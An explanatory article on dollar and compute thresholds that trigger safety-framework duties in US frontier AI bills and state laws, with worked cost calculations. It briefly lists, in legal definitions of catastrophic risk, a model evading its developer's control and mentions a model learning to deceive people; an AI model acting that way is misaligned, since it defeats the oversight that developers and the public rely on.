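# Spending thresholds that trigger safety and security frameworks in frontier AI regulation

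## What is a spending threshold, and what does it trigger?

A spending threshold is a dollar amount of spending on training or AI development above which legal duties apply. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball (2025), would require a developer that spends $1 billion on AI research and development within 36 months to publish a safety and security framework. This framework is the developer's own written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and for keeping its models secure. Developers below the threshold could choose whether to write one.

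Congress has not enacted such a rule, but the $1 billion figure now appears in other proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would impose much the same duty on developers that spend $1 billion over 36 months and meet further conditions. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the AI company Anthropic proposed rules in June 2026 for developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic's spending threshold is three times as high as the bill's on an annual basis, because it covers one year rather than three.

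Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support mandatory frameworks for frontier developers, but passage is uncertain because different parties control Congress and the White House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Rep. Lori Trahan is reworking the House bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Rep. Jay Obernolte. The changes it lists concern state law, incident reporting and audits, with no mention of the dollar figures.

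### Frontier models, training compute and catastrophic risk

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes large amounts of data and computing to build and serves as the basis for many other products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models. That definition is adequate for a report but too vague for a statute, because the set of most capable models changes every few months and a company cannot tell whether the law covers the model it is about to train. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, such vagueness leads some firms to overcomply out of caution and others to undercomply by accident and be penalized, while the public bears more litigation and gets less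 protection.

Drafters have therefore mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. The usual legal threshold, or operations threshold, is 10^26. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. The abbreviation FLOP refers here to the total and not to a speed, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and industry texts on frontier AI, expands it as operations per second.

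The law uses training compute only as a measurable proxy for risk, which is hard to measure directly. Models tend to become more capable as developers put more compute into them, and more capable models can do more harm, so compute is used to estimate capability, which in turn is used to estimate risk. The Institute for Law & AI paper warns that definitions with several layers of proxies are prone to stop serving their original purpose. Spending is one layer further removed from risk, since it pays for compute, along with staff and data.

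The risk at the end of this chain has its own legal definition. In Ball's draft, catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model will kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come about in one of four ways:

- someone creates and releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
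- a cyberattack takes place;
- the model, with little human intervention, does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The FRONTIER Act lowers the threshold for human harm to more than 50 people, requires that the harm arise from a single incident, and excludes information publicly available in similar form elsewhere. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI, also uses the figure of 50, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The $1 billion damage threshold is separate from the $1 billion spending threshold, and either could change without the other. European rules cover a broader range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to CSIS. In the United States, other laws ordinarily cover a hiring tool that discriminates,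 however many people it rejects.

### What a framework contains

A framework is essentially a company's set of commitments to act in certain ways if tests show that a model has certain dangerous capabilities. The conditions are capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must act. Ball's examples are expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and the ability to evade a developer's control. Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. For biological weapons, the developer tests whether the model can help with design beyond what public sources offer, and it must describe the limits of its tests as well as their results.

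Mitigations are the measures that follow, such as restrictions on what the model will output or a limited release to selected users. Ball also requires the company to state in advance which results would allow it to proceed and which would make it stop training or hold back a release. For example, if a test finds that a new model gives novices serious help in a laboratory, the framework should already require the company to add safeguards, test again, and keep the model from general release until it passes. Much of the value comes from making the decision before the company has a finished product and a launch date to defend.

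The rest of the document covers how the company runs itself, starting with how it secures the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The document also covers incident response, including whom the company notifies when something goes wrong, how quickly it does so, and whether it can promptly shut down the copies it hosts. The last topic is internal governance. In Ball's version, this means a named executive who is responsible for the framework, a separation between the people who evaluate models and the people who sell them, and a way for bad news to reach the board. Both Ball's draft and the FRONTIER Act extend the framework to models that a company uses only in-house.

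Proposals and state laws differ in how tightly a safety and security framework binds the developer that writes it. Under Ball's draft, developers choose their own thresholds, so a lax developer could choose lax ones. The main check is that the framework must be published, but the company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes its reasons and keeps an unredacted copy for five years. The FRONTIER Act is stricter. Developers must comply with what they have published, a federal official sets minimum requirements, and an outside auditor checks compliance every year. CSIS found that Illinois requires outside review, while California only asks developers to disclose whether they used it.

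Companies were making commitments of this kind before American law required them. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Anthropic later offered legislators a transparency framework as a template. State bills that stayed close to this practice then passed, first California's SB 53 in September 2025, then New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, and later Illinois's S.B. 315. California's earlier SB 1047, which would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, was vetoed in September 2024. CSIS concludes that the heaviest approaches failed and that the ones mirroring industry practice became law. That describes these bills fairly, but there are too few of them to prove that they passed because they resembled industry practice. The pattern also suggests a limit to such laws, since requiring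 large companies to do what they already do adds little burden and mainly prevents them from quietly stopping.

### Why have a size test at all?

Ball's definition of an AI developer includes anyone who fine-tunes an existing model, that is, trains it further for some new use. A student who adapts a downloaded model over a weekend would count. If a legislature asked every developer for a framework, it would be asking a great many people like this student, almost none of whom could build anything that meets the definition of catastrophic risk.

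Compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to the size of the company. Every developer covered by the rules, whatever its size, has to draft thresholds, run evaluations, review the document each year and pay lawyers. If this cost $2 million a year, an invented figure, a developer that spends $1 billion on AI over three years would spend about 0.6 percent of its annual AI budget on compliance, while a start-up that spends $10 million a year would spend 20 percent. Ball's draft gives this as the reason for limiting transparency duties to the largest developers in its opening findings. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, likewise describes requirements that rise with the size of the developer.

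Regulators also need a list of companies to watch before anything goes wrong. Most law about dangerous products can be applied after an injury to determine who caused it, but that is too late for harms on the scale of a biological attack. The FRONTIER Act would create such a list by having large developers register with a new official in the Commerce Department, who would keep a public registry, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The law has to decide which companies belong on the list using some fact about them that exists before any harm occurs.

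A size test, such as a spending threshold, allows a law to require evaluations before anyone knows which models could do catastrophic damage. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that a frontier model's capabilities are hard to predict before development and may not be apparent straight afterwards. Somebody has to run evaluations to find them, and running evaluations is a large part of what the framework requires. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities would therefore reward developers for not testing.

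A spending threshold can cover a company that spends heavily on harmless models and miss a small team that builds something dangerous. The FRONTIER Act instructs officials to set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, but no single number is likely to do this exactly. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise legislators to allow for changing both the metric and its value when it stops working.

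### What to measure, where to draw the line, which duty follows

Every threshold combines these three decisions, which can vary independently. Ball's draft contains two thresholds that differ in all three. For the safety and security framework, he measures the AI research spending of a company and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner) and sets the threshold at $1 billion. The other threshold is based on users. A developer with at least 25 million monthly users must publish a document describing how it intends its system to behave if minors may foreseeably use its products. The number of users matters for the second threshold because harm to children depends on children using the product, while a model that could help build a weapon is dangerous even with very few users.

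The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill of July 2026, combines a revenue threshold of $500 million with a requirement that training one system cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It requires companies to retain the ability to stop the system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A test of one model's training cost is a model-based trigger, while a test of everything a company spends on AI is an entity-based trigger. The FRONTIER Act also has a higher spending threshold of $10 billion, which adds continuing assessment by a licensed outside body to the other duties.

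Disputes about thresholds are easier to settle when it is clear which decision is being disputed. Someone who finds $1 billion too low may still accept spending as the measure, while someone who thinks spending is a poor proxy for danger will object to any figure. The duty that a threshold triggers also affects how accurate the measure and the figure need to be. If the law wrongly covers a harmless company, requiring it to publish a document wastes some money, but a power to halt its products could ruin it.

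### The accounting terms

Applying a dollar threshold requires accounting records of what a company spent. American companies generally prepare their financial statements under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules that determine when and how a cost appears in the accounts. Audited financial statements include an independent accountant's opinion, chiefly on whether they present the company's finances fairly under those rules.

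Under GAAP, a company accounts for a cost in one of two main ways. It expenses a cost when it charges all of it to the current period, as it ordinarily does with researchers' wages or a month of rented cloud computing. It capitalises a cost when it records the purchase as an asset and spreads the charge over several years. Companies usually capitalise chips that they buy for general use in their data centres.

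If a developer pays $30,000 for a chip that it expects to use for five years and then be worth nothing, it can spread the cost evenly and record an expense of $6,000 a year. After 36 months, it has paid $30,000 but recorded $18,000 as an expense, and the remaining $12,000 is still on its balance sheet as an asset. If it had rented the same computing for $30,000 over those 36 months, it would have recorded the full $30,000 as an expense.

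Whether a law counts payments or yearly accounting charges can determine whether a developer is covered. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of such chips and spreads the expense evenly over five years. If the law counts payments, the developer reaches the threshold on the day it pays. If the law counts only the yearly charges, the developer's total is $600 million after three years. With no other spending, it never reaches the threshold, because the test covers only the previous 36 months, which never include more than three of the five annual charges. The FRONTIER Act counts the full amount however the company books it, while Ball's phrase, "GAAP-recognized expenditures", doesn't make clear which amount counts.

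## Why did lawmakers first put a dollar figure on the training of a model?

The first frontier AI bills with a dollar threshold avoided these accounting questions by valuing the computing used to train a single model at market prices, regardless of what the developer had paid. California's SB 1047 took this approach in June 2024, when its author added a $100 million training-cost threshold so that the bill would not cover start-ups. Legislators in New York, Illinois and Michigan later used the same figure.

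### How SB 1047 gained a cost test

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses of the California Legislature passed it at the end of August after ten rounds of amendments. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the developer of a "covered model" to write a safety and security protocol before training began, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

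Until June, a model qualified as a covered model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to match a 10^26 model from 2024 on common benchmarks of general ability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so an operations threshold alone exempts increasingly capable models over time. The performance test would have covered those models, but it would also have covered more and more companies. If matching a 10^26 model from 2024 came to need only a tenth of the computing, many smaller developers could have afforded it and would have owed the same duties as the largest laboratories.

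The California bill's June 5 version replaced the performance test with a cost test. Training a covered model now had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Because computing tends to get cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million, and the bill would then exempt the model.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two investment firms that had criticised the bill, explained that he wanted to avoid covering start-ups by accident. His targets were "the well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models", as quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, wrote that the change "severely weakens" the bill. The two men could agree about what the amendment did and still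 disagree about whether a law should stop covering a model once it becomes cheap to train, since small companies can then afford to train it but it is no less dangerous.

The most advanced models of the time were trained with roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on June 18. The committee expected the operations threshold to need changing, possibly in either direction. Better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model capable of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Or 10^26 models might prove harmless, and testing them would waste the regulator's time once models a hundred or a thousand times larger existed. The committee therefore proposed letting a state agency revise the operations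 threshold from 2027.

The bill gave the agency no power to change the $100 million figure. The committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to pass another law if a training run of 10^26 operations came to cost less than that and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) likewise expected $100 million to buy more computing over time. The bill also raised the figure each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer prices. With inflation at 3 percent, the threshold would reach about $116 million after five years, while the price of the computing would probably have fallen.

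### What the costing rule said

In the final text, the California Legislature required the cost to be "calculated using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", with those prices "reasonably assessed by the developer".

Because the rule used market prices, it assigned the same cost to a training run whether a company rented its chips or owned them, even though a company with its own data centre may pay far less for an hour of computing than a cloud customer does. Nobody had to examine the company's accounts or decide how many years a chip would last. The rule also left out wages, data and all other costs besides computing.

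The June version used prices "at the time of training", which could mean any day in a run that lasts for months. The final version used prices at the start of training. This fits the rest of the bill, since the developer had to have its protocol in place before training and so needed to know beforehand whether the bill applied. The developer could look up prices on the start date, but would still have to forecast how much computing the run would use.

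Leaving the assessment to the developer was the weakest part of the rule. Cloud companies charge less for an hour of computing when customers commit to a year or more than when they buy on demand. The definition named no price index and did not explain how to average these prices. A developer near the threshold could choose among several defensible figures, and the word "reasonably" was the main limit on its choice.

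### From chip-hours to a training cost

The calculation has two steps. The developer first works out how many chip-hours the run needs, a chip-hour being one chip running for one hour, and then multiplies them by an hourly price:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × 3,600)

training cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second. The run would take 1.2 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 33.3 million chip-hours.

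SB 1047 covers the model only if training it costs more than $100 million. The cost is about $117 million at $3.50 per chip-hour but about $83 million at $2.50, and it passes the threshold when the price rises above $3.00. Both could be market prices on the same day if $3.50 is the on-demand price and $2.50 is the price for a long commitment. A simple average of the two gives a cost of exactly $100 million, which leaves the model outside the bill.

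The cost also depends on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. If poor software leaves them idle while data loads, halving their sustained speed, the same run takes 66.7 million chip-hours and costs more than $100 million at any price above $1.50 per chip-hour. A less efficient developer is therefore more likely to be covered than a more efficient one training an equally large model.

Timing has a similar effect. Suppose the market price of computing falls from $3.50 to $2.80 within a year, and a second company then repeats the first company's run exactly. Its model costs $93 million and is exempt, although the two models are equally capable. The operations threshold treats both models alike, but at the lower price the cost test alone determines whether a run of this size is covered.

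### The separate test for fine-tuned models

SB 1047 also assigned responsibility when one company trained a model and another modified it. In the June 5 version, a fine-tuned model counted as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The committee's version replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text kept that number and added a cost threshold of $10 million, again based on cloud prices on the day the work starts. A company that passed both thresholds while fine-tuning a covered model became the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the original developer kept its responsibilities.

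The committee doubted that this was a sensible place to draw the line, because fine-tuning can change a model with very little computing. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. OpenAI's guidance indicated that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times less text. The original developer would therefore have had to answer for a vast range of changes that other people could make, and the committee wrote that it was not clear this was possible.

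Lawmakers added the $10 million figure in August to reassure people who build on openly released models. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, no government agency could change the figure, so smaller fine-tuning projects would never create duties. With the chips in the example above, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 8.3 million chip-hours and cost $21 million at the lower price of $2.50 per chip-hour, so the cost test would have made no difference until the price fell below $1.20. It was meant to protect small projects if computing became much cheaper or if the agency lowered the operations threshold.

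### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. According to a California Senate press release, he then convened the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

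Wiener had already answered a similar complaint in a July letter. Y Combinator, one of the two investment firms, had argued that 10^26 operations might not capture the capabilities or risks of future models. Wiener replied that all publicly released models were below the threshold and that testers had examined them for highly hazardous capabilities. The threshold thus spared developers from testing models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He added that the state agency could adjust the operations threshold as the science developed. Elsewhere in the letter, he noted that people harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer.

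His evidence about existing models was relevant, but it could not show what a future specialised model could do. The agency's power to adjust the operations threshold would not have helped much either. If a company had spent $2 million training a model to design viruses, the agency could have cut that threshold to a thousandth of its level and the bill would still have exempted the model, because it cost less than $100 million. The cost test that Wiener added to protect start-ups therefore made Newsom's objection harder to answer. Small developers can still be sued, but only after the harm has occurred.

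Restoring the old performance test would not have solved this problem, because it relied on benchmarks of general performance, and a model that only designs viruses might do badly on those. The objection does not support a lower dollar figure either, since a threshold of $2 million would cover a great many harmless models in order to reach a few dangerous ones. Supporters can more plausibly argue that a cost threshold is meant for large general-purpose models, whose abilities are hard to predict, and that legislators can deal with specialised models in a separate law with a different test. SB 1047 would still have been incomplete, but it could have been worth passing anyway.

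### New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, with almost no opposition, according to *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The bill's last amended version, S6953-B (New York Legislature, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), kept California's $100 million threshold and its use of cloud prices but changed what the threshold measured.

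It defines compute cost as the cost of the computing in a model's "final training run", at "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training starts. Again, the person doing the training assesses the cost. The word "published" improves on California's rule, because an outsider can check a published price more easily than a private quotation.

The words "final training run" make the measure narrower. The first print of the bill, before the New York Legislature amended it, counted the computing "used in training a model". If a developer spends $60 million on experiments and abandoned runs and then $90 million on the run that produces its model, it has spent $150 million on computing. Under the last version, however, its compute cost is $90 million and the act does not apply. The act does not define a final training run, so it is unclear whether a developer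 must count later stages of training, such as rewarding a finished model for correct answers.

The act applies to "large developers", defined as those that have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models. An ordinary frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, so anyone who has trained one has already met the spending requirement. The requirement matters because of a second kind of frontier model, which can cost far less to train.

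The second kind is made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The smaller model can be trained at a fraction of the cost, so a test of size or cost alone would miss it. The RAISE Act counts it as a frontier model if the larger model was one and the distilled model's own compute cost exceeds $5 million. With the chips in the earlier example at $3 per chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 6 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the run in that example.

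The $100 million threshold for total spending exempts small companies that distil other people's models. A start-up that spends $8 million distilling a rival's frontier model has trained a frontier model of its own, but it would have to do this 13 times before its total passed $100 million and it became a large developer. A laboratory that is already a large developer must have a protocol and appropriate safeguards in place before it releases even an $8 million distilled model.

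The $5 million had a different role in the first print of the bill, where it was part of the definition of a large developer. Every distilled version of a frontier model was itself a frontier model, however little it cost. A laboratory that spent a few hundred dollars on a distillation experiment would have created another frontier model and taken on duties for it. Applying the figure to distilled models instead removed this burden. It also means that even the largest laboratory can distil a model for $4.9 million without creating a new frontier model, however capable that model is.

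The amendments also made the cost figure less visible. Under the first print, large developers had to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year and hire an outside auditor, and the maximum fine for a first violation was 5 percent of the reported cost. This gave developers a second reason to choose a low price, since it would lower the maximum fine. The last version dropped the reporting duty and the audit and set the maximum fine at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company could then conclude that it was below the threshold without showing anyone its calculation.

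S6953-B does not adjust its thresholds for inflation and gives no agency the power to update them. The spending total has no time limit, so a company that has passed $100 million remains a large developer even if it stops training frontier models. Universities are exempt for their academic research. If a developer transfers all the intellectual property in a model, the buyer takes over the duties, so the seller cannot eliminate them by transferring the model to a company that has never trained one.

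Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing on changes with its sponsors (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The amended act replaced the cost test with a test of whether a company's revenue exceeds $500 million, the figure California's SB 53 also uses (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

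### Illinois and Michigan

Bills in two other states used the same dollar figures without the operations threshold. In February 2025, Illinois Rep. Daniel Didech introduced HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*. It covered anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with computing worth at least $100 million at "prevailing market prices of cloud computing". Michigan's HB 4668, which Rep. Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, combined a $5 million threshold for a single model with a $100 million threshold for the total for all models in a year.

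| Bill | Cost of one model | Total cost | Operations threshold | Date of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, final text | Over $100 million | None | Over 10^26 | Start of training |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over $100 million, or over $5 million if distilled | Over $100 million, no time limit | Over 10^26, except for distilled models | Start of training |
| Illinois HB 3506 | At least $100 million | None | None | Not stated |
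| Michigan HB 4668 | At least $5 million | At least $100 million in 12 months | None | When the developer uses the computing |

The Illinois bill didn't specify which date's cloud prices to use when valuing a training run. If prices fell, a developer might value an old run at the lower prices and claim that the bill no longer covered it.

Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, defines a frontier model as one with more than 10^26 operations or a compute cost above $100 million. Because either test is enough, the definition is broader than California's or New York's. Meeting it would benefit a developer, since the bill would shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that include publishing a safety and security protocol. Illinois later enacted a different frontier AI bill, S.B. 315.

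The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) resembles both the Illinois and New York bills. Like Illinois's HB 3506, it requires regular reports on the period from 120 to 30 days before publication. Its dollar figures, $5 million for one model and $100 million in total, match those in the first print of New York's RAISE Act from three months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) also described the New York legislation as similar. The overlap suggests that the drafters worked from common material, although none of the three bills refers to another.

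The same figures apply differently in Michigan, because the bill adds up the cost of all the foundation models a developer trained in the past 12 months. A company that trains 13 models at $8 million each in one year would be covered, because its total is $104 million. New York's act would not cover it unless the models were distilled from frontier models. However, a company that trained one $130 million model two years ago and nothing since remains a large developer in New York, provided the run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not under Michigan's test. Michigan also values computing at the price when the developer uses it. This tracks changing prices more closely than a single price from the first day, but the developer cannot know its total until the work is done.

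Michigan has not passed the bill. The Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House* (2025) records that in September 2025 the Judiciary Committee recommended sending it to the Committee on Communications and Technology. The House referred it there on March 19, 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025), and LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* showed no further action by June.

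## Why test the company's spending instead of the model's?

All four bills start from the cost of training particular models, and even Michigan's yearly total is a sum over models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a July paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed that the law cover developers based on their yearly spending on advanced AI research, regardless of which models they train. Ball wrote the paper with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House science office.

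### How o1 weakened the compute threshold

An operations threshold works well if training compute largely determines what a model can do, as it roughly did for several years. Caputo (2025) describes how regulators could follow the companies that were scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They could estimate what kind of advance the next model would be from the resources going into its training run. The rules could then apply to large companies, which are best able to handle the burden. He sees growing evidence that this period is ending, with serious consequences for laws that assume it will continue.

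OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. It had trained the model to work through a problem before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Many people had expected a much larger model than GPT-4 instead. o1 did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and better still when it had more time to think. An operations threshold leaves out inference compute, the computing that a model uses while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a lecture in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the new approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Brown was describing his own company's product, but the direction of the change isn't in doubt, since Google, DeepSeek and other companies soon copied the method.

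The smaller o1-mini is a stronger example than o1. Observers disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. OpenAI did not publish o1-mini's size, so the evidence for it is thin. It comes partly from a Microsoft paper that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, a number that may be wrong.

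Later work has identified more gaps. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after the training stage, repeats four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying below an operations threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using unusually large amounts of inference compute. The paper still recommends the threshold as a first screen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

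As computing prices fall, more companies also cross a fixed operations threshold. An agency could raise the threshold, as SB 1047 would have allowed, but that would exempt more models like o1-mini.

### What counts as training compute?

A legislature that accepts training compute as the measure still has to define it. This used to be easy, since pretraining took about 99 percent of the total. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a list of questions that a definition would have to answer:

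- Developers use existing models to generate training data. Does the computing behind this synthetic data count towards the new model?
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved copy. Does the repeated work count twice, and does an experimental technique count if it brings no improvement?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computing that runs it become training compute? If only some of it does, where is the line?
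- Suppose a covered model discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor with far fewer operations. Does the successor count because of its ancestry? Does it matter how much of the discovery was the work of human researchers, and do the successor's own successors count as well?

The two authors worry that each question has several possible answers. States could choose differently, so that one state's law covers a model and another's does not, and developers near the threshold would favour whichever answer kept them below it. Regulators would then have reason to investigate training practices in detail, which would place some burden on everyone and improve safety little.

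*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) shows that experts disagree about what developers should count. It agrees with the European Commission that developers should count data curation and the "teacher" models used in distillation, and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that they can leave out openly available resources. But it rejects earlier advice to leave out repeated computation and discarded branches, because developers could then exclude substantial parts of their work.

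Whether the law covers a model can depend on which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on its final run, 1.5 × 10^25 on stretches that it had to repeat, and 0.8 × 10^25 on synthetic data. The final run alone is below the 10^26 threshold, and adding the synthetic data brings the total to only 9.8 × 10^25. Adding the repeated work instead brings it to 1.05 × 10^26, so the law would cover the same model.

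A law could avoid these questions by regulating what people do with AI. The Carnegie paper's example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, credit and other services. Because the bill defined decisions broadly, a business might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Such a law also addresses some dangers too late, because a customer can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

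### Risks that belong to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the most serious risks do not come from the features of any model. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded algorithmic secret and use it to build powerful models. A developer might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems it relies on for safety. A developer might also quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. Rules about how a developer tests and releases its models would not address any of these risks.

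Other risks come from combining models. One of their examples is a company with two models, a capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but together they could be dangerous. A developer might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with too little compute to pass the threshold, and the resulting system could be more capable than a single large model that the law covers.

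One argument for testing the company's spending is based on an analogy to financial regulation. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, but it regulates many banks and insurers as companies. A drug takes years to develop, and the manufacturer seldom does anything after release that makes it more dangerous. A bank's products depend on how the bank operates, so a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Frontier AI resembles banking because developers keep changing their systems and have to keep watching for attacks. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses relied on one system, a single attack could cause failures across the economy, even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon.

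The analogy is weaker for a model whose weights the developer has released than for one it hosts. The developer can't monitor or shut down copies that other people hold, so a released model is more like a drug that has left the factory. The analogy also supports regulating companies more than it supports using spending as the measure. Bommasani and colleagues mention that American law gives extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. A bank's assets give some indication of how much damage its failure could do, since other people's money is tied up in them. A research budget is only an input and is much more loosely linked to possible damage.

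These examples are good reasons to impose duties on the whole company, but they don't show which companies should have those duties. A legislature could require every developer that has trained a model with 10^26 operations to guard its secrets and vet its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a law a possible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the drawbacks of measuring models. The case for spending as the trigger therefore depends mainly on the weaknesses of training compute as a measure.

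Company-wide duties also avoid the need to define a new model. If a law requires a report for every new model, someone has to decide when a fine-tuned or recombined model counts as new. The Carnegie paper suggests that developers could instead report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in the systems they train, store or use. They would also report major decisions between those dates, such as a change likely to bring a large gain in capability.

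### The sample trigger

The paper offers two short definitions as a model for legislators. The first defines "covered artificial intelligence research and development" as "any activity intended to develop or train one or more advanced artificial intelligence models" on extensive and varied data. The activity must have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, solve problems in several fields, and adapt or reason at or above the level of typical human cognition.

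The second definition, "covered frontier developer," applies to a person or entity that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on this research or plans to spend more than that in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan call the language illustrative and say that legislators could choose another amount or count only what a company spends on computing. Legislators could also combine a spending test with a computing test and require a developer to meet either or both.

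The paper gives several reasons to test the company's spending. The group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do, so the trigger should need fewer updates. A legislator without technical training can also follow company budgets more easily than training methods. Finally, a high threshold spares start-ups and keeps regulators focused on the five to ten American firms that the paper places at the frontier. This last advantage depends more on how high the threshold is than on what it measures, since a high enough operations threshold would spare start-ups too.

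Because planned spending counts, a company can tell from its budget, before it trains anything, that it will need a safety and security framework. But budgets are easy to adjust. A company that plans to spend $980 million and ends up spending $1.1 billion is not covered in the first year, but its past spending brings it under the law the following January. The delay is at most a year, though that is a long time in AI development.

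Measuring spending by calendar year creates a more lasting gap. A developer that spends $900 million a year for three years spends $2.7 billion without ever meeting the sample test. The 36-month period in Ball's draft statute would cover this developer in its second year.

### Which counting problems disappear?

Testing the company's spending mostly avoids the questions about synthetic data and failed runs. If a developer pays $300 million for a run that fails and another $300 million to repeat it, the company has spent $600 million, and nobody has to decide which model the first run belonged to. The total also includes the cost of producing synthetic data and of experiments that lead nowhere. Counting those experiments makes sense if the purpose is to identify companies working at the frontier.

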